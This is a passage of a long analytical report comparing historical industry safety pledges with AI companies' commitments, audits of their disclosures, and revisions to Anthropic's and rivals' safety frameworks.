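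It is therefore hard to say how much the pledge itself achieved, since the companies would probably have needed the same trials without it. The pledge did add protection if the FDA weakened, because a president can't easily rush the approval of a vaccine that no company has submitted. It also served the companies' interests. The chief executives said it would help "ensure public confidence", and a harmful vaccine from one company could have frightened people away from all of them. Chemical companies also shared a reputation, yet their Responsible Care program didn't make its members cleaner.

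### What the surviving promises had in common

The table compares the promise or duty at the centre of each case.

| Case | Made jointly with competitors? | A single act outsiders could check? | Outside body able to refuse approval or money? | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | No | No: disclosure depended on Boeing's judgment | Yes, but it left many checks to Boeing's staff | No |
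| Ford Pinto | No | No | Not for rear-end fires when the car went on sale | No |
| Responsible Care | Yes | No: a general aim to improve | No | No faster improvement than non-members |
| Bermuda Principles | Among the public laboratories, but not with Celera | Yes: daily release | Yes: the funders | Yes |
| Vaccine pledge | Yes | Yes: no application before Phase 3 results | Yes: the FDA | Yes |

Both promises that held had all three features, so we can't tell from them alone which feature mattered most. Among the failures, Responsible Care shows that a joint promise can fail when it is vague and nobody enforces it. Boeing shows that a regulator with the power to refuse approval may not use it if the company controls what the regulator knows. The disappointing results of certification also suggest that an outside check achieves little unless it covers the result people care about. Most plausibly,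 an outside body protects a promise only when it can easily see whether the company has kept it.

Other differences could explain why the two promises survived. The vaccine makers had to keep their pledge for only a little over ten weeks before the first application, whereas chemical companies had to keep theirs indefinitely. Both surviving promises also helped the people who made them, by blocking patents in one case and reassuring the public in the other. Most of the public laboratories were non-profit and couldn't go bankrupt by losing to Celera, although their scientists cared about credit.

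Among AI promises, the White House commitments most resemble Responsible Care. Companies signed the same text, which mostly set general aims, and no outside body could withhold approval or money from a company that fell short. A promise not to release a model until a named outside tester had published its results would be closer to the vaccine pledge, especially if a regulator could block the release.

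These comparisons need caution because the cases are famous for having gone wrong. Suppose companies run 100 large engineering projects, 80 of them under heavy competitive pressure, and 5% of each group ends in disaster. There will be four disasters under pressure and one without it. Someone who studies only the disasters will find competitive pressure in four of the five and may well blame it, even though it made no difference. Boeing's managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room, which looks damning after two crashes, but many successful projects must have had one too. Airbus faced the same competition, and its A320neo had no comparable disaster.

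Promises that survived pose the same selection problem. People remember the Bermuda Principles and the vaccine pledge because they held, while fewer histories describe the scientific norms that quietly disappeared in other races. The evidence on Responsible Care is less affected by this problem because King and Lenox measured both members and non-members across the industry instead of starting from an accident. They found that membership made no clear difference, and this is a better guide to what usually happens to a vague, unenforced promise than cases chosen because of an accident.

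## Audits of what AI companies promised and what they did

King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because American plants had to report their toxic emissions to the government. Nobody keeps a comparable record for AI companies. Researchers who audit them mostly use checklists or expert reviewers to judge what the companies publish about themselves. Four audits each cover several kinds of commitment. They agree on a good deal, but Kevin Klyman of Stanford helped write three of them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the four were independent.

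### The White House and Seoul commitments

Companies said they would follow the eight White House commitments of 2023 until regulation covered the same issues. At first the commitments applied only to models more powerful than any already released, so they would not have covered a company that never built a model more powerful than GPT-4. That September the White House changed the comparison to each company's own best model.

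Wang and colleagues searched for documents the companies had published by the end of 2024 and gave each company a point for every indicator its documents satisfied. Two researchers separately scored every company and agreed on 76% of the 480 yes-or-no decisions. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording in the commitments. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

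| Commitment | What companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking | Mark AI-made audio and images so that people can recognise them | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish each model's abilities, limits, risks and safety evaluations | 64% |
| Societal risk research | Support safety teams, safety research, privacy and child protection | 55% |
| Information sharing | Tell other companies and governments about dangers | 53% |
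| Red-teaming | Have staff and outsiders attack models to find faults | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Apply AI to problems such as climate change, and educate the public | 35% |
| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who find weaknesses | 34% |
| Model weight security | Protect unreleased models from theft | 17% or 23% |

Watermarking is the best-kept commitment, partly because companies that make no audio or images got full marks. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%, which is still the best result. Six of those eight help run the industry's shared standard for labelling content, so they share its cost. Labelling is probably also cheap and unlikely to delay a launch.

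Wang and colleagues report two different averages for the worst-kept commitment, protecting model weights. The averages differ because Palantir, a data company, has a score of zero in their text and 100% in their table.

All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which helps sell them, but only five reported the results of safety evaluations. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams adequate resources or authority.

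Two of the commitments address fairness in their details. The red-teaming commitment lists bias and discrimination among five kinds of risk to look for, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had covered all five. The public reporting commitment includes discussing societal risks such as bias, which seven companies did.

The scoring is generous to companies that act inconsistently. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Some companies have claimed credit that Wang and colleagues would not give them. For example, Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. The only funding listed in their paper is a Stanford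 fellowship.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from several continents signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The commitments require more than the White House text. Each company must publish a safety framework and set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable. If it can't keep a model's risks below those thresholds, it must not develop or release the model.

The easiest of these promises to check is the one to publish a framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from a campaigning non-profit, covers seven of the signatories. Five had published a framework by June 2026. The French company Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai, which signed as Zhipu AI, had not, although the deadline had passed sixteen months earlier. Neither company is among the leaders, so neither had first place to lose, but both might have feared falling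 further behind. Mistral's leaders have also consistently played down the risks of frontier AI, which would explain its missing framework even without competitive pressure.

### Secrecy since GPT-4

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 with a technical report that left out the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape" and the safety implications of large models. Three years earlier it had published the size of GPT-3 and the main sources of its training data. The timing fits the competitive reason, since the change came four months after ChatGPT's success had set off a race with Google. Citing competition was also awkward for a company that had promised at its founding to share its research, which makes that reason more credible. Safety may have mattered too, since the omitted details could also have helped a reckless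 developer.

In October 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities began rating AI companies on how much they disclose. Each edition of their index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about the resources behind a company's main model, the model itself, and how people use it. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) gave GPT-4 full marks for describing its capabilities, but only 20% for disclosure about its data and 14% for disclosure about its computing power. The average score rose from 37 in that first edition to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 41 in the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025).

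The fall is an imprecise measure of how much companies changed, because Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 questions unchanged, made several others stricter, and scored Chinese companies for the first time. Part of the earlier rise also came from a new method in 2024 that let companies publish new answers in reports written for the index, which they did for about 17 questions on average. Fourteen companies submitted such a report in 2024, but only seven did in 2025.

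Rankings are a better guide than averages, because harder questions affect every company. Among the six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second-last in 2025. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously published. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, raised its score from 25 to 66 over the three editions, yet it stopped disclosing the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model, all of which it had published in 2024.

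Companies disclose least about the data they train on. They scored an average of 15% on the properties of that data, such as its size and languages, compared with 25% on how much people use their models and for what, 26% on computing power and 32% on risks. They averaged 69% on how they release and update models, which customers need to know. Twelve of the thirteen companies published tests of their model's capabilities when they released it, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published tests of its risks at that time.

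Competition explains some of this pattern. Rivals would most like to know about a company's data and computing power, and the models thought to have used the most computing power come from the companies that disclose least about it. But copyright lawsuits also give companies a reason to hide their data. Wan and colleagues point out that companies in the same industry disclose very different amounts. IBM answered every question about the resources behind its model and scored 95 overall, while Mistral and the image company Midjourney answered none of those questions.

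The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, which may want such information before they buy. This resembles older industries, where competition gave buyers more of whatever they rewarded. But none of the three builds the most capable models, so they also have fewer secrets worth keeping. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a bad score but gain little from a very good one.

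Ten of the 23 companies the researchers contacted did not take part. One of the ten said that this kind of transparency did not suit companies that sell to businesses, although such companies took the top three places. The 13 that took part could contest their scores before publication, and their challenges raised the average by almost ten points. Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the scores were final.

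### The late system card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a system card. It had promised the White House that it would report on significant new models, including the results of safety evaluations. Within days anyone could use the model for free. Google said that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. It published a card on 16 April, which critics said was only a few pages long and did not mention Google's safety framework. Google published fuller results later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google denied this.

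Whether Google broke its promise to the White House depends on whether an experimental model that millions of people can use counts as a significant release. If it doesn't, a company can put off its duty for as long as it calls the model experimental. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index avoided this question by checking only whether a company had published risk tests at release, and it gave Google no point for Gemini 2.5.

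In the worked example with four promises, publishing a system card was the promise most likely to survive competition, because a card is quick to write. Google did publish its card, but late. If the tests were complete at launch, as Google said, publishing the results then would have taken almost no time, and the delay looks more like a low priority than a response to pressure. If the tests were incomplete, waiting for them might have delayed the launch by up to three weeks in a close race, and competition would be a much better explanation. Outsiders could not tell which was true without the missing card.

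### Bias, workers and emissions

Developers say less about their models' effects on society than about the models' abilities. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers published with their models with 183 evaluations from after release. The developers' reporting on social effects was sparse and often superficial, and their reporting on bias and environmental impact declined over time.

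Academics and non-profits covered bias more thoroughly, since anyone with access to a model can test for it. They could not do this for the working conditions of content moderators or the infrastructure used in training, because only the developer has the records. In interviews, developers said such disclosures often get low priority unless they help a product's adoption or the law requires them. Economic theory predicts that a company would neglect these disclosures even if it had no competitors.

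Labour was one of the two lowest-scoring subjects in the 2023 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, with an average of 17%. BLOOMZ, a model from a volunteer research project, scored 86% on labour, while none of the nine companies scored above 29%. We would expect this gap if commercial pressure discourages disclosure, but volunteers who set out to work in the open would probably have published more anyway.

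Ten of the thirteen companies in the 2025 edition disclosed none of the key information about the energy, carbon or water that went into their main model. Among the largest American technology companies, only Meta published anything. It estimated that training Llama 4 emitted 1,999 tons of greenhouse gases, or zero after counting its purchases of renewable energy.

Google and Microsoft publish their company-wide emissions every year, so outsiders can check their progress on a promise that has a number and a date. Google aims to cut its emissions to half their 2019 level by 2030. Its 2025 environmental report shows that the emissions covered by this target had instead risen 51% by 2024. To meet the target, Google would have to cut them by two-thirds in six years, or about 17% a year. Microsoft promised in 2020 that by 2030 it would remove more carbon from the air than it emits and cut its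 own emissions by more than half. By its 2024 financial year, its emissions were about 23% higher than in 2020.

These figures are a reason not to expect too much from measurement. Theory predicts that companies will protect the promises that outsiders can see, and both companies still have their targets and publish yearly reports. But their emissions have moved further from the targets, because customers and investors reward new data centres much more than lower emissions. The promise may have had some effect. Google's emissions from powering its data centres fell by 12% in 2024 even though the centres used 27% more electricity, but increases in its other emissions more than offset this. Competition probably contributed to the overall rise, since a company that stopped building data centres would fall behind its rivals, although a monopolist facing the same demand for AI would also have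 built many.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stronger action against catastrophic risks from AI, and its largest donor is Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. For its July 2026 index, seven unpaid outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta got a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

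The averages in the table use the American grade scale, on which an A+ is worth 4.3, a C is worth 2 and an F is worth 0. *Existential safety* means readiness for extreme risks from AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Average of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− | D+ | 1.6 |
| Current harms | B− | C | C | D− | 1.3 |
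| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C | C− | 1.2 |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | 1.0 |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− | D+ | 1.0 |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | 0.4 |

Even the leaders' testing had large gaps. None of the nine companies had run a controlled trial of how much its current flagship model would help someone cause serious harm. Almost none had arranged a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of its model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use".

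In the most serious retreat that the Future of Life Institute reports, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold, in some cases by making the pause depend on competitors. The same four companies also dropped their bans on military use between 2024 and 2026.

Yet in the months before the index appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a verifiable pause that well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would all join. Race models predict that companies will refuse to pause alone but offer to pause together. We would also expect this from a company that wants credit for a promise it will probably never have to keep.

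Six of the seven companies graded in both this index and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous July, scored higher in 2026. The seventh, xAI, fell from 1.23 to 0.65. Since the winter edition of December 2025, however, four companies' grades have fallen and only Meta's has risen. Companies have weakened their promises to stop while publishing longer frameworks and running more tests, and an average grade can hide the weaker promises. The experts and indicators also changed slightly between editions, so small differences mean little.

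Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the graders are known for serious concerns about advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights, whose business customers can add whatever safety controls they need. This is a fair point about some safeguards, but it doesn't explain why Mistral lacks the safety framework it promised in Seoul.

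Companies also earn credit on two of the ten information-sharing indicators for cooperating with the institute's own projects, one for answering its survey and the other for endorsing a 2025 statement it organised against developing superintelligence. Five companies answered the survey, including the top four.

The index can't show whether competition caused the retreat, because it is based on the assumption that competition is a problem. The Future of Life Institute says competitive pressures may reward profits over safety, and it publishes the grades to create pressure in the other direction. Its evidence that four leading companies weakened the same kind of pledge is still useful because anyone can check it against the companies' documents.

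### The families ranked by score

| Rank | Family | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transparency | 64% for public reporting to the White House standard; 41 out of 100 in the 2025 Transparency Index; 1.6 for information sharing in the AI Safety Index |
| 2 | Safety testing | 35% for red-teaming; 32% for disclosing risks; 1.0 for risk assessment |
| 3 | Fairness | No score of its own; seven of sixteen companies discussed societal risks; reporting on bias declined |
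| 4 | Welfare | 17% for disclosing labour practices in 2023; ten of thirteen companies silent on their main model's environmental impact |

In this ranking, only the placement of transparency above safety testing has much support, because it holds in all three scored audits. Fairness could belong in second place, since more companies in the White House audit discussed societal risks (seven) than published safety evaluations (five). Welfare would rank much higher if child protection were its only component, because at least ten of the sixteen companies earned the point for child protection. That high score fits the experiments in which a clear norm weakened the replacement excuse. None of the three scored audits has an indicator for model welfare.

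The ranking resembles the order that economic theory predicts, with promises to workers at the bottom and routine disclosure near the top. But a low score doesn't show that competition weakened a promise, because companies may never have kept it.

The scores also measure what companies disclose better than what they do. Eleven companies got zero for model weight security in the White House audit, but within a year eight of the thirteen companies in the Transparency Index were disclosing their measures, some of them because they were asked to for the index. Some of those measures may already have been in place at the time of the audit. Scores can also be too high, because a company can publish a long report on a hasty test. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful.

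Audits based on documents probably overstate how well companies keep promises of transparency compared with other promises. A company can keep a promise to disclose something just by publishing a document, so an audit of documents can check whether it did. A promise to test also requires weeks of work, and no document can prove that the work was done.

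## How companies rewrote their safety frameworks

Anthropic published nine versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. It keeps the old versions online, so anyone can compare them to see which duties it deleted, made conditional, kept or added.

### The original duty to pause

In version 1.0, Anthropic set itself if-then rules. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, the company had to protect it with a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level. Anthropic defined levels 2 and 3 in detail and left the higher levels mostly blank, hoping to fill them in later. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place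 before reaching the next level.

Anthropic's 2023 announcement, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, compared the policy with the safety testing of cars and aircraft before they go on sale. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic, unlike Boeing, could rewrite its own rules rather than having to satisfy a regulator. Anthropic's board had to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the company's directors. The announcement also called the commitments a "current best guess".

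The table sorts the main changes since then, most of which Anthropic records in a changelog at the end of the policy.

| Version | Deleted or loosened | Made conditional on rivals | Added or tightened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Interval between full rounds of tests, from three months to six; several fixed testing rules | | Threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Promise to define the next level's tests in advance | | Threshold for helping states develop weapons |
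| 2.2 (May 2025) | Protection against theft by sophisticated insiders at level 3 | | |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | General duty to pause | Duty to delay | Safety roadmap, risk reports, external review |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | | | Statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 (April 2026) | | | Trust's power to request reviews and approve reviewers |
| 3.3 (May 2026) | Part of the biological weapons threshold | | Another part of the same threshold |
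| 3.4 (July 2026) | Regular staff's access to fully unredacted risk reports; threshold for speeding up AI research | | Duty to disclose every redaction |

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy kept the central duty not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. Anthropic also admitted some failures from the policy's first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out everything a model can do, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin that version 1.0 called for. Anthropic then relaxed the deadline and replaced the fixed margin with a looser requirement. It said that testing every three months had forced its staff to test often instead of thoroughly. This is plausible, but a company in a hurry to launch models would have wanted the same change.

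Version 2.2 is more suspicious because Anthropic narrowed the level 3 security standard just as the company had to start meeting it. In May 2025, Anthropic first applied level 3 safeguards to a model and also stopped requiring level 3 security to protect models from sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who wants to steal one. Previously, it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued, perhaps correctly, that level 3 was about large numbers of people getting hold of an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen if someone finds a way to trick the model than if someone steals it.

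### Why Anthropic removed the duty

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have obliged the company to publish a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing harmful goals, but would not in itself have forced a pause. Still, the company was getting closer to the levels at which its old rules could become burdensome. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the general duty to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), explaining that it had chosen to "restructure the RSP before we reach these higher levels".

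The main argument in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) is that the danger to society depends on every developer. If a careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the same argument more bluntly in his remark, relayed by Semafor, about competitors "blazing ahead". Yet Anthropic also acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the duty because of a competitive loss it expected rather than one it had already suffered.

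Anthropic also gave reasons that had less to do with rivals. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but passing these tests didn't prove that they were dangerous either. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such trials finish, the company already has more powerful models. Some of the safeguards for higher levels might also be impossible for one company to achieve. RAND, a research organisation, had judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the old structure by choosing easier safeguards for those levels, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

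The ambiguous tests are a weak reason for removing the duty to pause, because Anthropic already applied the stricter safeguards when it wasn't sure whether a model had crossed a threshold, and by its own account the burden was reasonable. The possibility that nobody could build a required safeguard is a better reason, because the old policy would then have stopped Anthropic indefinitely while its rivals carried on. But a duty to pause only takes effect when the safeguards aren't ready, so this objection applies to any such duty that one company takes on alone.

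### Was the old policy binding?

Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, accused Anthropic of abandoning its commitments to slow down or stop alone. He also complained that Anthropic was the first company to write a second, weaker framework for complying with the law, which contains no binding rules on models used only inside the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists these among nine of Calvin's complaints. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Dario Amodei's long reply defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

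Some critics doubted the old duty to pause long before version 3.0. One commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to Anthropic's announcement *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, argued that the company had presented the policy misleadingly, that the policy did not strictly require a pause, and that Anthropic was unlikely to pause in practice. Stelling and colleagues found a provision about competitors in Anthropic's framework in 2025, so even the old duty had some exceptions.

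*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay supporting the rewrite, argues that the policy could achieve its early aims without "ironclad" commitments. For instance, if many companies adopted a safeguard, lawmakers might later treat it as the minimum. Voluntary policies might also be the best available option if there was no political will for regulation.

Anthropic followed its own procedure for changing the policy and had warned from the start that the policy would change, so in that narrow sense it did not break its word. But in the changelog for version 2.0, Anthropic described "our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. Most people would take this to mean that the company would stop even when stopping hurt the company. Outsiders can rely much less on a commitment that the company can revise whenever keeping it is about to do so.

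### Duties that depend on rivals

Version 3.0 replaced the general duty with an appendix on competitors. The appendix applies to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that could dramatically speed up research in fields such as AI itself.

The appendix requires Anthropic to delay in two situations. The first applies when Anthropic has such a model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic must then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic must then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

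In a further clause, Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to match a much better safeguard introduced by a competitor, if it could do so at similar or lower cost. The promise does not necessarily include a delay.

The race model of Armstrong and colleagues predicts a duty to delay only while ahead, since the leader's safety in the model equals its lead divided by its enmity and falls to zero when the lead does. The match is imperfect because safety in the model shrinks gradually, while Anthropic's duty ends abruptly. The match also doesn't prove that Anthropic acted out of self-interest. A company that cared only about the world's safety might write the same clause if it believed that pausing without a lead would just put a more careless company ahead.

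OpenAI's 2025 clause has the opposite default, keeping its requirements in force until a rival's careless release. Even then, OpenAI has to meet several conditions before adjusting them. Google DeepMind was vaguer in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, writing that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. It did not specify what rivals would have to do or how it would announce a change.

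The table compares what OpenAI and Anthropic must do when a dangerous model is ready.

| Situation | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The company is clearly ahead | Keep its requirements | Delay until the risk is contained or the lead is gone |
| Rivals are close, and all have strong safeguards | Keep its requirements | Delay until it matches them |
| Rivals are close, and one has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May adjust its requirements | No duty to delay |
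| Rivals are close, and nobody knows how good their safeguards are | Keep its requirements | Probably no duty to delay |

In the third situation, one careless company is enough to free both of the others from their commitments. The clauses could also interact. If OpenAI lowered its requirements in response to a careless release, Anthropic would find it harder to conclude that all its competitors were being careful, so it would be less likely to have to delay.

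The fourth situation is probably the most common, and it is where the two clauses differ most. OpenAI needs evidence before it can relax a requirement, while Anthropic's duty to delay begins only once it has evidence. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in and will have to use its best judgment. Secrecy among companies therefore weakens Anthropic's clause in particular, much as it undermines safe pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

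Anthropic has softened the appendix's message since February. In version 3.1, it clarified that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, and the current text adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. These changes make a voluntary pause easier to defend to investors, but they don't oblige Anthropic to do anything.

### What Anthropic added

Anthropic's new safety roadmap publicly lists goals for security, safeguards, policy and keeping models' behaviour in line with the company's intentions. Anthropic calls the goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and grades its own progress. It also promises to try not to relax goals just because it can't meet them. Anthropic hopes the roadmap will protect work that can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

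The early results are encouraging for goals that don't slow Anthropic down. One goal, due by 1 January 2027, was to find ways around its own biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays people for discovering weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company reached this goal ahead of schedule, on 6 October 2026, with an automated system, though Anthropic assessed the result itself.

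Anthropic must also publish a risk report every three to six months. Unlike a system card, which mostly describes one model, a risk report covers all the company's public models and some internal ones. In each report, Anthropic must explain how the models' abilities, the ways they could cause harm and the company's safeguards relate to one another. It must also explain why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk.

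The rules for these reports let Anthropic use a version of the replacement excuse. It may defend going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already create. If it argues this when the danger from the whole industry is high, it must compare its abilities and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Trust must approve the report. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms. These conditions make the excuse harder to use carelessly, but a company that meets them can still go ahead.

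Anthropic must get an outside review when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that readers can't judge the risk. Reviewers see a nearly complete version, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they shouldn't depend entirely on companies like it for their income. Since version 3.2, the policy has required the Trust to approve the reviewers and allowed it to request a review in other cases. This partly addresses a problem also found in credit ratings, where the company being rated chooses and pays the rater.

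Anthropic has narrowed some of its internal disclosure. Under version 3.0, all staff with regular clearance would see the full risk reports, and Anthropic presented this access as a check on what it withheld from the public. Since July 2026, it has had to show the full text to only 200 employees, though a misleading omission would still be hard to hide from that many people. The other employees get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information as reasons for the change.

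### A threshold moved, then reached

Anthropic's threshold for speeding up AI research now determines when the strictest parts of its policy apply, and the company has defined it in three ways. In version 3.0, a model had to be able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the threshold was met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI had plausibly helped to double the rate of progress Anthropic would expect without much help from AI.

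Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. Anthropic illustrates this with a baseline year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold improvement overall. At double the rate, one year would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one.

In July, version 3.4 added a requirement that the rate also be double the fastest that Anthropic has observed over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Suppose that without AI's help progress would have slowed to fourfold a year, and that AI's help raises it to sixteenfold. This meets the April test, because two years of fourfold progress now happen in one (4 × 4 = 16). But if the fastest earlier rate was ninefold a year, the July test requires 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect progress that feeds on itself, and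 that a steady overall rate might mean AI was only offsetting a slowdown from other causes.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's models as of 15 July, a week after the company made the threshold harder to reach. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports METR's calculation that figures in the private version of the report implied progress at 1.97 times the earlier rate. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold.

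On 10 November, Anthropic declared in a filing for its stock market debut that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. If the company had moved the threshold just to avoid its duties, it would probably have kept denying that it had reached it. But Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so the disclosure may have had more to do with investors' need for accurate information than with the policy.

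The declaration probably does not oblige Anthropic to delay anything. Amodei has written that leading American companies "are rarely more than a few months apart", according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. If so, Anthropic can hardly have clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, which one duty to delay requires. The other duty requires strong evidence about every competitor's safeguards. The declaration makes compulsory outside review more likely, although this is also uncertain. Anthropic doesn't think its newest released model meets the threshold by itself, and it is still "evaluating the implications" of the declaration.

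METR's outside review made public a disagreement with Anthropic about the threshold, which could not have appeared in an ordinary system card. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Withholding it protects Anthropic's lead and may also slow the race, so the redactions don't show which motive mattered more. Either way, competition has made the reports less useful to the public.

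### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access their employees have, and Anthropic committed to doing so whether or not others did. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff this access, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. METR can disclose that Anthropic redacted something and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

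OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. A request is weaker than a veto, but a delay could matter a lot if it lasted past a model's release.

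This may be a race to the top, and Amodei (2026) describes how one might work in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. If so, competition for staff would strengthen safety promises. But this is an executive's account of the company's own influence. The White House accord of September 2026 also recommended similar steps for the whole industry, so OpenAI may have been responding to the government rather than to Anthropic.

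Embedded evaluators can describe a danger but can't stop a release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's stock market filing that Anthropic would accept such evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also told investors it would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to improve AI. A company that believes this has a reason to prefer evaluators to a pause.

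### Competition, or rules that didn't work?

If competition drove the revisions, we would expect companies to have dropped duties to stop and kept duties to report. Most of Anthropic's changes fit this pattern. It removed the duty most likely to delay it by months and added several that mainly take staff time. It also kept its level 3 safeguards against biological weapons and promised to maintain or improve them whatever its rivals do. These safeguards are expensive, but they mostly add to the cost of serving customers rather than delay the next model. In theory, competition should weaken such promises less than promises that delay new models.

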